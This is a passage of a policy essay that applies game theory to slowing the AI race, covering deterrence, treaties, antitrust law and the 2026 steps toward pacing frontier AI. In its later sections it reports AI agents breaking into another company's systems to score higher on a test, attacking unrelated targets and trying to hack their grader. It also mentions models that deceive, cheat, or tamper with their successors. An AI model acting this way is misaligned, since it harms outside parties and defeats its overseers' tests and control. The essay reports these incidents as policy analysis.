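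Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to make these threats predictable. Governments would discuss which activities are unacceptable, try mild interference before anything violent, and eventually add inspections. The main red line would be fully autonomous AI research.

Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues object that sabotage may not be much of a punishment. A country loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or is attacked for ignoring it, so it might as well try. In the RAND example, mutual restraint is worth 6 and racing alone is worth 6.6. The objection holds if sabotage only returns the racing country to 6, because then even a 99% chance of success doesn't deter racing. If sabotage leaves the country with only 4, a chance of success above about 23% is enough to deter it.

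Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined rival. The rival has to spend money on protection, and threats aimed at the riskiest methods give it a reason to choose safer ones. This is a more modest aim than stopping the race.

Sabotage also deters a country only if the country can avoid it by holding back. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Because sabotage in this model is a way of defecting rather than a punishment for it, a country that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to slow down. Root finds that powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a first strike make the rivalry less stable, but that shared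 catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

Other critics doubt that a government would carry out the threat. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also thinks superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so there would be no obvious moment to attack. Each side would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough, in what he calls a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

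Hendrycks and Khoja answer that red lines can be useful without being exact. The United States has suggested that it might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how devastating the attack would have to be. But a power cut from such an attack is much easier to notice than the growing use of AI in a company's research. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than supporters of MAIM admit.

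The speed of progress matters too. David Abecassis, another critic, warned that autonomous research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put this at months or years. If Abecassis is right, a country would have to attack before its rival crossed the red line, which would make a mistaken attack more likely.

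Hendrycks and Khoja respond to many of these worries by pointing out that an uncontrolled race for superintelligence would also tempt countries to attack each other. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the alternative to MAIM is peace, but it is less persuasive as an argument against an agreement with inspections, which could reduce the fear behind an attack without requiring either side to prepare one. They see deterrence as a path to such an agreement, because governments may refuse inspections until they have a strong reason to accept them.

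MAIM also resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. In the Cold War, each side could survive a first strike and retaliate, so neither gained by attacking. MAIM relies on attacking first, as Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge. According to Tan, waiting to retaliate would not work because a country that lost the AGI race could not strike back. A nuclear first strike becomes less attractive as the expected war becomes more destructive, but in Tan's model, the severity of an AI disaster does not affect whether a country should deploy AGI before its rival.

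The threat of sabotage may work only temporarily, if it works at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better chips and algorithms to make dangerous projects smaller and harder to find. They think deterrence could still buy time for safety research, while increasing the risk of war. It might also encourage governments to build AI systems that are good at policing rivals, which could be more inclined to seek power.

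Mazarr suggests that the two countries instead watch each other closely, prepare their societies to withstand harm from AI, and promise not to attack each other's AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise favours preparing for whatever happens over trying to win the race or slow it. RAND has also argued that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it copes better with the disruption.

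This kind of resilience would raise B, the value of coming second, and a country can begin building it without anyone's permission. But resilience may also reduce the harm a country expects from a disaster, which would make racing look safer. If B rose to 6 while c fell to 0.5, a country that raced alone would gain 0.8 and lose only 0.5, and the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

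## Judging whether anyone has the incentive to change the rules

To set up penalties, inspections and shared prizes, somebody has to negotiate the agreement, pay the inspectors and punish the cheats. A slower race benefits everyone, including those who did none of this, so each player has a reason to leave the work to others. This is the strongest objection to the idea that the players can change the game. If they can't cooperate within the race, it is not obvious why they would cooperate to make rules that would end it.

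### The second-order problem

Some scholars had explained institutions by pointing out that people are better off with them. The political scientist Robert Bates objected in 1988, in a passage that Ostrom quotes in *Governing the Commons*, that this explains why people want institutions but not why anyone supplies them. He argued that even if new rules would benefit every player equally, each would try to enjoy them without helping to create them. The attempt to escape the dilemma is therefore "subject to the very incentive problems it is supposed to resolve".

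Enforcement raises the same difficulty. Ostrom also quotes the social theorist Jon Elster, who asked why a selfish worker would shun a colleague for refusing to join a union. Shunning someone is a burden on the person who does it, while all the members benefit from a stronger union. The members could reward those who shun, but then somebody would have to provide the rewards.

These problems make each other worse. Without monitoring, nobody can trust a promise to keep the rules, so there is little point in drafting rules.

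Coordination is easier in a stag hunt, because players who have agreed on restraint have no reason to break the agreement. But Bates noted that players who all want an agreement may still want different ones. For example, the United States and China might both prefer some limit on AI to a race, but disagree about which one. Freezing each country's computing power at its current level would preserve the American lead, while an equal limit for both would let China catch up.

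The usual solution is an enforcer who profits from order. A business owner organises the workers and keeps the profit, and a ruler organises the subjects and keeps part of the taxes, so both have reason to monitor and punish. A government could do the same for AI companies on its own territory, but no government has authority over both the United States and China. Ostrom also warned that relying on an outside enforcer can be a "sleight-of-hand" if nobody explains why the enforcer would act.

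Ostrom's main reply was that some people do solve the problem, so a theory that implies it can't be solved must be wrong somewhere. She thought scholars had been too pessimistic because they assumed that every such problem was a prisoner's dilemma and that people never change the rules of the game they are in.

*Learning from regulatory failure*, an experiment published in 2024, suggests that efforts to change the rules tend to stop before anyone sets up enforcement. Groups shared a pool of resources and could discuss how to manage it. Almost all (96%) agreed on a plan to conserve it, but only about a third set up penalties for breaking the plan. The groups with penalties did better, with a median of 398 tokens compared with 358 for the rest. But groups chose whether to have penalties, so those with penalties may have done better because they were more cooperative to begin with.

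### When a player will pay for the rules

Paying for rules is also a game, and its structure can differ from that of the race. Suppose a system of rules and inspections would raise each of two players' payoffs from 5 to 6 and would cost K in total. Each player decides whether to offer to pay. If both offer, they split the cost, and if only one offers, that player pays all of it.

| Total cost K | Both pay half | A player pays alone | The other pays alone | Neither pays | Game |
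|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6 | 5 | Chicken |
| 1.4 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 6 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2.4 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 6 | 5 | Deadlock |

When K is below 1, either player would rather pay the whole cost of the rules than go without them. Each would still prefer the other to pay, so they may waste time waiting, but neither can truthfully say the problem can't be solved.

When K is between 1 and 2, neither player will pay alone, although both gain if they share the cost. This is a prisoner's dilemma with a simple solution. Each player can promise to pay half on condition that the other pays too, and get its money back otherwise. Refusing then leads to no rules and a payoff of 5, while agreeing leads to 5.3, so neither can gain by leaving the whole cost to the other. A developer that pauses alone can't protect itself this way, because it can't get back the months it lost.

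Above 2, the rules cost more than they are worth, and even two perfectly cooperative players should leave things as they are.

Unequal stakes can make a rule change more likely. If one player would gain 1.8 from the new rules and the other only 0.2, the first would change the rules alone if K was below 1.8. A country that is much more worried than its rival, or a company with much more to lose from a disaster, might therefore set up a system that benefits everyone.

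The example assumes that the rules work once somebody has paid for them. In reality, K includes years of monitoring and can grow, as in Gan's model of a pause, so an agreement may stop being worthwhile after it has started.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

Countries can refuse to join a treaty and can usually withdraw from one. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Barrett concluded that a treaty must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that it gives each member a reason to stay even though no higher authority can force them to.

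*Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes how existing members can reward a country for joining by doing more themselves, and punish it for leaving by doing less, although doing less also hurts the remaining members.

A simple model of this kind, with invented numbers, shows why the number of countries matters. Each country that restrains itself gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1, but gives up 2.5 to do so. Three members are enough to make a treaty worthwhile, since each then gets 3 − 2.5, or 0.5. If one of them left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop and the country that left would get nothing. All three therefore stay. A fourth country would get 1.5 inside the treaty but 3 outside it, because the other three would carry on without it.

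| Countries | Members of a stable treaty | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 100 | 3 | 3% |

Barrett similarly concluded from two more elaborate models that self-enforcing treaties can do little better than no treaty when many countries share a resource.

Negotiators can improve on this by changing what countries get from joining. A minimum-participation clause delays the treaty until enough countries have ratified it, so no country has to go first. In theory, a clause requiring all 100 countries could stop any of them from free-riding. But if one refused, the other 99 would each get 96.5 by going ahead without it, so the reluctant country has no reason to believe they would abandon the treaty. One of Barrett's models accounts for this problem by counting only punishments that the parties would not prefer to renegotiate when the time came.

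Countries can also make conditional commitments, in which each promises to match what the others do. According to *Earth stewardship*, a prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination problem if every nation preferred to do its part once a majority had committed. That helps because states find it relatively easy to coordinate but struggle to enforce cooperation, as Barrett (2016) argued in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*. But *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* points out that such promises are only "cheap talk" if countries are free to break them.

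Trade restrictions penalize countries that stay outside a treaty. In the example, a country that joins an existing treaty gives up 2.5 and gains 1, so joining is worthwhile only if the penalty for staying out is above 1.5. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argued that a treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance. If it punishes members that break the rules but not countries that stay out, a member facing punishment can simply leave. He also warned that severe trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Members lose trade too, and outsiders may doubt that members would accept the loss.

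Payments can have the same effect as penalties. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes a scheme in which countries pay into a fund and get money back in proportion to how much they cut emissions, so leaving means giving up future refunds. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* finds that rewards work best while few players cooperate, and that penalties become useful once more do. Negotiators could apply both ideas to AI, for example by having developers deposit money they would lose if inspectors caught them racing.

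The AI race differs from these models because a developer outside an agreement might defeat the others by building the decisive system first, while a country outside a climate treaty only benefits from other countries' efforts. Three careful developers out of five would therefore probably not stay in an agreement without the other two, so an AI agreement needs nearly every developer close to the frontier.

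### What earlier agreements changed

Governments and scientists have restrained several dangerous technologies, with mixed success.

| Agreement | What changed the payoffs | Who paid | Could others see cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Loss of reputation, and later of research funding | Scientists, through delay, and their funders | Usually, once someone published |
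| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Public anger over fallout, with underground tests still legal | Each side ran its own detectors | Yes |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Giving up missiles removed the other side's missiles too | Both sides | Yes, with inspectors |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Little except the shame of getting caught | Nobody funded an inspectorate | Rarely |
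| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Trade bans on outsiders, aid for poorer members | Mainly rich countries | Mostly, but slowly |

The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated the treaty in 1987 to limit CFCs, a group of chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Every UN member later ratified it. Rich countries stopped producing CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* attributes this partly to hard limits that tightened over time and to a ban on trading the chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

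The treaty could take effect only once 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. Poorer countries had more time to comply and, from 1990, received money from a fund that richer countries financed. American officials had estimated that cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone, which is the case where K is below 1.

In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The violation took years to detect, but that was acceptable because the ozone layer changes slowly. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas an AI developer that stops training larger models has no obvious substitute that would earn as much.

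The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without signing a treaty. The pause failed on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union, after preparing in secret, began a large series of tests. The United States resumed testing underground two weeks later, but needed until April 1962 to start a major series in the atmosphere. The delay didn't decide the Cold War, because both sides already had enough weapons to deter an attack.

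In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Radioactive debris made violations of the narrower ban easy to detect, and the ban barely constrained their weapons programmes. France and China did not join, and they kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. A complete ban followed in 1996, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and several have not. A minimum-participation clause like this one protects countries that join early, but it can also let one country block the treaty for everyone else.

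Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which also limited future behaviour, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, with inspectors from the other side watching. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. Verification could expose a party's cheating without making that party want the treaty.

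The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying precedent for AI. President Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little need of them, so the convention required the United States to give up almost nothing more. The convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and within about two years was hiding a huge weapons programme behind Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. As with AI, much of the equipment also had legitimate uses, and outsiders could not tell what a building was used for by looking at it.

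Scientists organised the recombinant DNA moratorium themselves. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, researchers everywhere complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safety precautions. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding. The moratorium was easy to keep because it lasted only months, the biotechnology industry hardly existed, and the researchers wanted to publish their results, whereas AI companies can profit from work they never publish.

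### How AI differs

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) makes the pessimistic case. It scores each outcome from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) for two players and for humanity. In the long run, sustainable fishing scores 4 for all three, because overfishing eventually destroys the fish stock. In the AGI race, mutual restraint scores 4 for humanity but only 3 for each developer, who could still get 4 by racing alone. AI does not run out as people use it, the first developer to reach AGI may end the game, and rivals can't easily see each other's safety failures. The essay concludes that AGI is a permanent prisoner's dilemma.

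It adds that nuclear weapons had stabilising features that AI lacks. A country could survive an attack and retaliate, tests left traces, and diplomats had decades to build trust. An AI race might take only years.

The comparison is too favorable to fisheries, where damage often becomes visible too late. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992 only after the stock had collapsed. The word "permanent" is also too strong. As the essay acknowledges, the game becomes a stag hunt if both players come to believe that racing would probably cost them control. The essay suggests that sharing evidence of failures and monitoring computing power could help.

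One such failure changed Sam Altman's mind in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused its own training, and he later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. A warning can therefore change a company's behavior before a catastrophe, at least if that company was responsible for the failure. It is less clear whether a warning would change a rival's behavior, or whether the effect would last after the shock faded.

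Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, doubted treaties partly because he thought governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see how much they could gain by breaking an agreement. He also pointed to the poor record of treaties on climate change, which he considered a dramatically easier problem.

But taking AI seriously could also make a treaty more stable, if it raised governments' estimates of the danger more than their estimates of the prize. The climate comparison is also weaker than it looks, because nearly 200 countries share the climate and Barrett's models predict that treaties among so many will do badly. He also argued that the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, lacked the enforcement it needed.

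By contrast, few companies work at the frontier of AI. White House official Ryan Baasch counted "at least five" leading laboratories, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Even with the main Chinese developers, the number is closer to 10 than to 200, and two governments have authority over most of them.

Because the supply of advanced chips is concentrated, members of an agreement could also punish outsiders more precisely than with a general trade ban. But the United States has already carried out part of this threat. A country that already can't buy the best chips loses less by staying outside, so an offer to restore its access may be more persuasive than a threat to withhold it.

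Few players and a narrow supply chain make an agreement easier to set up. They help much less with Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout, which depends on how quickly a violator could gain a decisive advantage. The Soviet Union's surprise resumption of nuclear testing in 1961 gave it a lead of several months in atmospheric testing. A similar lead near the end of an AI race could matter far more.

Large private gains are another obstacle to changing the rules. Rival companies cooperate when they receive the benefits. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. The sharing cost them little and protected their revenue. A slowdown would reduce their revenue, and most of the benefit would go to people other than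 their shareholders. Governments represent those people, so they have a stronger reason than the companies to pay for the rules.

### Whether rivals may legally agree to slow down

Competition law further discourages agreements between companies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explained that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms. But courts condemn agreements to limit output whatever the reasons, and a joint pause closely resembles such an agreement.

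A safety defence might fail even if a court agreed to hear it. An association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. Felstead thinks a court might treat catastrophic AI risk differently, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

The features that make a joint pause trustworthy also make it legally risky. A company that pauses on its own breaks no law because it has made no agreement, but a joint pause that names its trigger, requires members to notify each other and punishes defectors gives a court clear evidence of an agreement. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) considers it somewhat safer legally for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test models and order pauses. The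 paper also covers milder forms of cooperation, such as joint safety testing, which companies may avoid for fear of breaking the law.

This fear has a basis in recent events. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. On 18 September, six days after the company heads publicly agreed that a slower pace was needed, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies had made an illegal deal that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. If a court accepted this claim, it could become risky even to say "we will if you will" in public, which is how players in a stag hunt reassure each other.

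Suppose each company in the earlier example expects the legal risk to cost it 0.5, which raises the total cost K by 1. A system that cost 0.6, which either company would have paid for alone, now costs 1.6 and needs both to pay. A system that cost 1.4 now costs 2.4 and is no longer worth having.

Governments could remove much of this burden. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, while Altman said that companies need not wait for one. The administration reacted coldly. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* conveys the same objection, that the companies want protection from new competitors.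 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican critic of the technology companies, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

The suspicion is reasonable, because companies that may legally discuss how fast to develop AI could also discuss prices, or agree to keep a profitable product scarce. That risk justifies limiting and supervising their talks, but not forbidding them. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan.

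The agencies could issue guidance quickly, and they have an opportunity to do so. In February 2026 they asked for comments on guidance to replace their withdrawn guidelines from 2000, according to a submission from the Mercatus Center. But a letter from the Justice Department does not stop customers or state governments from suing. Congress could offer firmer protection, and Felstead's earlier article for Lawfare suggested copying the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. A law requiring every developer to stop at a defined danger threshold would be best, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but Felstead thought such a law unlikely in the near future.

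Competition law does not excuse companies from trying to change the rules. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a competition lawyer, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. American law also generally protects companies that lobby together for legislation, and even the subscribers who are suing don't object to such lobbying.

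### Conditions for a feasible change

Money or legislation could meet most of the conditions below. The fourth is the hardest to meet in the case of AI, because payments and laws don't help if a hidden project can finish before anyone responds.

1. Every member prefers the proposed restraint to a race, or another member is willing to pay it enough to change that.
2. The agreement includes everyone who could finish first while it lasts, or keeps the necessary chips from those outside it.
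3. One player gains more than the whole cost of the rules, or the players can make their contributions conditional on each other's.
4. Members can detect a violation and respond before it becomes decisive.
5. Members would still want to carry out that response when the time came.
6. Each member continues to do better inside the agreement than outside it, including when AGI seems close.
7. Competition law allows the companies to keep their promises, or a government requires them to.

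## Applying the tests to the 2026 attempt to slow frontier AI

In the second half of 2026, people inside the AI companies tried to create some of these conditions. Staff asked for the means to slow AI down, chief executives called for a slower pace, six companies signed a safety accord with President Trump, and Anthropic delayed the training of its next model. Such steps can change the payoffs, what rivals can observe, or only what people have said. Talk alone can help in a stag hunt, but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

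### A request for the means to slow down

By 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies had signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The letter soon had 1,171 signatures. The signers thought that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to back international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

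The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. A developer in a stag hunt may be racing only because it believes its rivals want to race. The signatures of its rivals' most senior scientists are some evidence that those rivals don't want to, although most of the signers do not decide how fast their companies develop AI.

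A developer also has to trust all of its close rivals. Suppose it has three, and will hold back only if it is more than 50% sure that all three will too. If it is 70% sure of each, and they decide independently, it is only 34% sure of all three. To pass 50%, it would have to be about 80% sure of each. Real companies watch and copy one another, so the confidence needed in each is probably lower. But a single company that nobody trusts can still keep the rest racing.

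### The September essay and the reaction to it

Over the summer, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. In the worst case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Amodei described these agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

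This was one of his two reasons for publishing *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. The other was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the start of the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement.

Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Studying them would have been like learning about human psychology from bacteria. By 2026 models could deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers had plenty to study. This partly answers the worry that slower development would hold back safety research by depriving it of new models. If the existing models already show the faults that matter, researchers can make progress without better ones.

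The four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported the first of these endorsements the same day. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) adds that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented and Washington called the idea a hoax. White found in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers around the world could not agree on how to balance safety and innovation.

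Nvidia's commercial interests could explain Huang's dissent even if he sees as much danger as the others do. Nvidia sells chips to the competing companies, so it may earn more when they all race than when they all hold back. Even if its customers are in a prisoner's dilemma and would be better off slowing down together, Nvidia could prefer that they keep racing.

The chief executives gave up nothing by endorsing the general idea of a slower pace, and nobody could have worked out in nine hours what it would require of each company. Their endorsements did make it harder for any of them to claim later that no rival was willing to discuss slowing down.

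### What the three steps were for

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

| Step | What it could change | Who has to cooperate | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators working inside each company | What outsiders can observe | Each company, for its own evaluators | Anthropic had let a team in |
| Common standards and speed limits in the democracies | What a company gains by racing alone | Rival companies, and governments to permit or require it | Six companies had agreed to discuss safety standards |
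| Coordination with China | What each country knows about the other, and later what it gains by racing | The Chinese government | The United States had taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents |

Only the speed limits would directly reduce the temptation to race. Amodei's plan starts with the evaluators because nobody could enforce a speed limit without a way to check that companies were complying.

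### Letting evaluators in

Anthropic started with the step it could take alone. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to test its models and safeguards. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes how, in mid-October, the company began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The team's six members have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

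Outside testers used to see a model mainly just before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also do damage inside the company before its release, for example by tampering with its successor. Apollo has an interest in concluding that embedded evaluators are necessary, because it wants to work as one, but the Hugging Face case supports that conclusion.

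The effect on the race depends on how much the evaluators can tell outsiders. METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic does not want to disclose commercially sensitive facts about its training and computing power, and it can make METR redact some sensitive findings. Rivals may therefore learn whether Anthropic keeps its safety promises without learning how capable its unreleased models are.

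In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams can become more reckless when they see how close their rivals are, which is a reason to keep capabilities secret. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can break down if rivals take too long to see each other's progress. If the companies first agreed on a limit, evaluators could address both problems by reporting only whether each company had stayed within it.

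They would also need a way to measure progress. Parekh notes that Amodei credited OpenAI with a new metric based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity score is easier to check than a promise to be careful, as long as every company tests its models on comparable text and none of them trains on the test text.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from the inside. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its government supervisor. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

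Gyges is right that METR could not stop Anthropic from racing. METR can still be a useful source of information, because outsiders would notice if Anthropic threw METR's team out. They would be much less likely to notice if friendly evaluators softened their findings. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess, and that nobody has yet settled how to pay for their work or what they should report.

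Evaluators at Anthropic also don't tell Anthropic anything about its rivals. If the companies are in a stag hunt, one of them can move first by letting itself be watched, which works if the others would respond by holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, being watched only helps its rivals judge how much time they have.

### An accord without penalties

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) lists in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

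1. Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during training as well as after release. These should also keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of them and see that the company acts on them.

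None of the four controls limits how fast a company can develop AI, so a signatory could comply fully and still race. The controls may well make racing less dangerous, which is worthwhile, but that can also make companies more willing to race.

The accord creates no legal requirements, and President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". The vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

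A company that breaks the accord therefore risks mainly its reputation, and only if someone finds out. The external auditor could make discovery more likely. But as Mascellino describes the arrangement, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so rivals don't see the report and can't respond to it.

The board committee may have more force than it seems to, because American shareholders can sue directors who ignore serious warnings about safety. After two 737 Max aircraft crashed, shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety, and the parties settled for $237.5 million in 2021. Directors who receive regular reports of dangerous behaviour by an AI model would find it hard to claim they did not know about it. Still, a settlement of that size would be small next to the gain from winning the AI race.

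The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the accord leaves open the possibility that governments might one day turn the measures into law. These meetings could become the forum for coordination that Amodei wanted, if the companies were confident that competition law allowed them to discuss the speed of development. So far, the accord has changed what the companies have promised and may later change what outsiders can observe, but it has not changed the reward for racing.

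### The hotline with China

In September the White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, in connection with a state visit that President Trump hosted. Amodei applauded the effort in a footnote to his November essay.

A hotline makes sense when AI agents have begun to break into outside systems by accident. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power company, China might take it for an attack by the American government. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation. In a similar agreement in 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other at once of an accident that could detonate one of its nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up any weapons under that agreement, and a hotline doesn't require a country to slow its AI research.

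It could still affect the race by changing beliefs. Honest reports of accidents could convince both governments that the danger is high, and show each that the other thinks so too. But a government has good reasons to hide an accident, especially one that shows how capable its AI has become. After the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, Soviet officials said nothing in public for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. A Chinese or American AI accident that stays inside one company's computers would release no radiation for other countries to detect.

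Amodei wants more cooperation with China on safety but also tighter controls on it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his call to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese developers from using data centres remotely, and crack down on distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. These measures could give American companies a longer lead and therefore more time for safety. They also give China less reason to cooperate, because a country that expects to stay behind has more to gain by racing. Unless Amodei offered to relax the controls in return for inspections, he would be asking China to agree to a pace at which it never catches up.

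### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed that Congress regulate companies at or near the frontier. The law would follow five principles:

- A company must assess the risks every time it begins to train a frontier model or use it internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers must examine the models, and the government may block their release, internal use or training.
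- Outside evaluators get roughly the same access as employees.
- A company must wait before it uses a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- A company may not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless their safety and security have improved to match.

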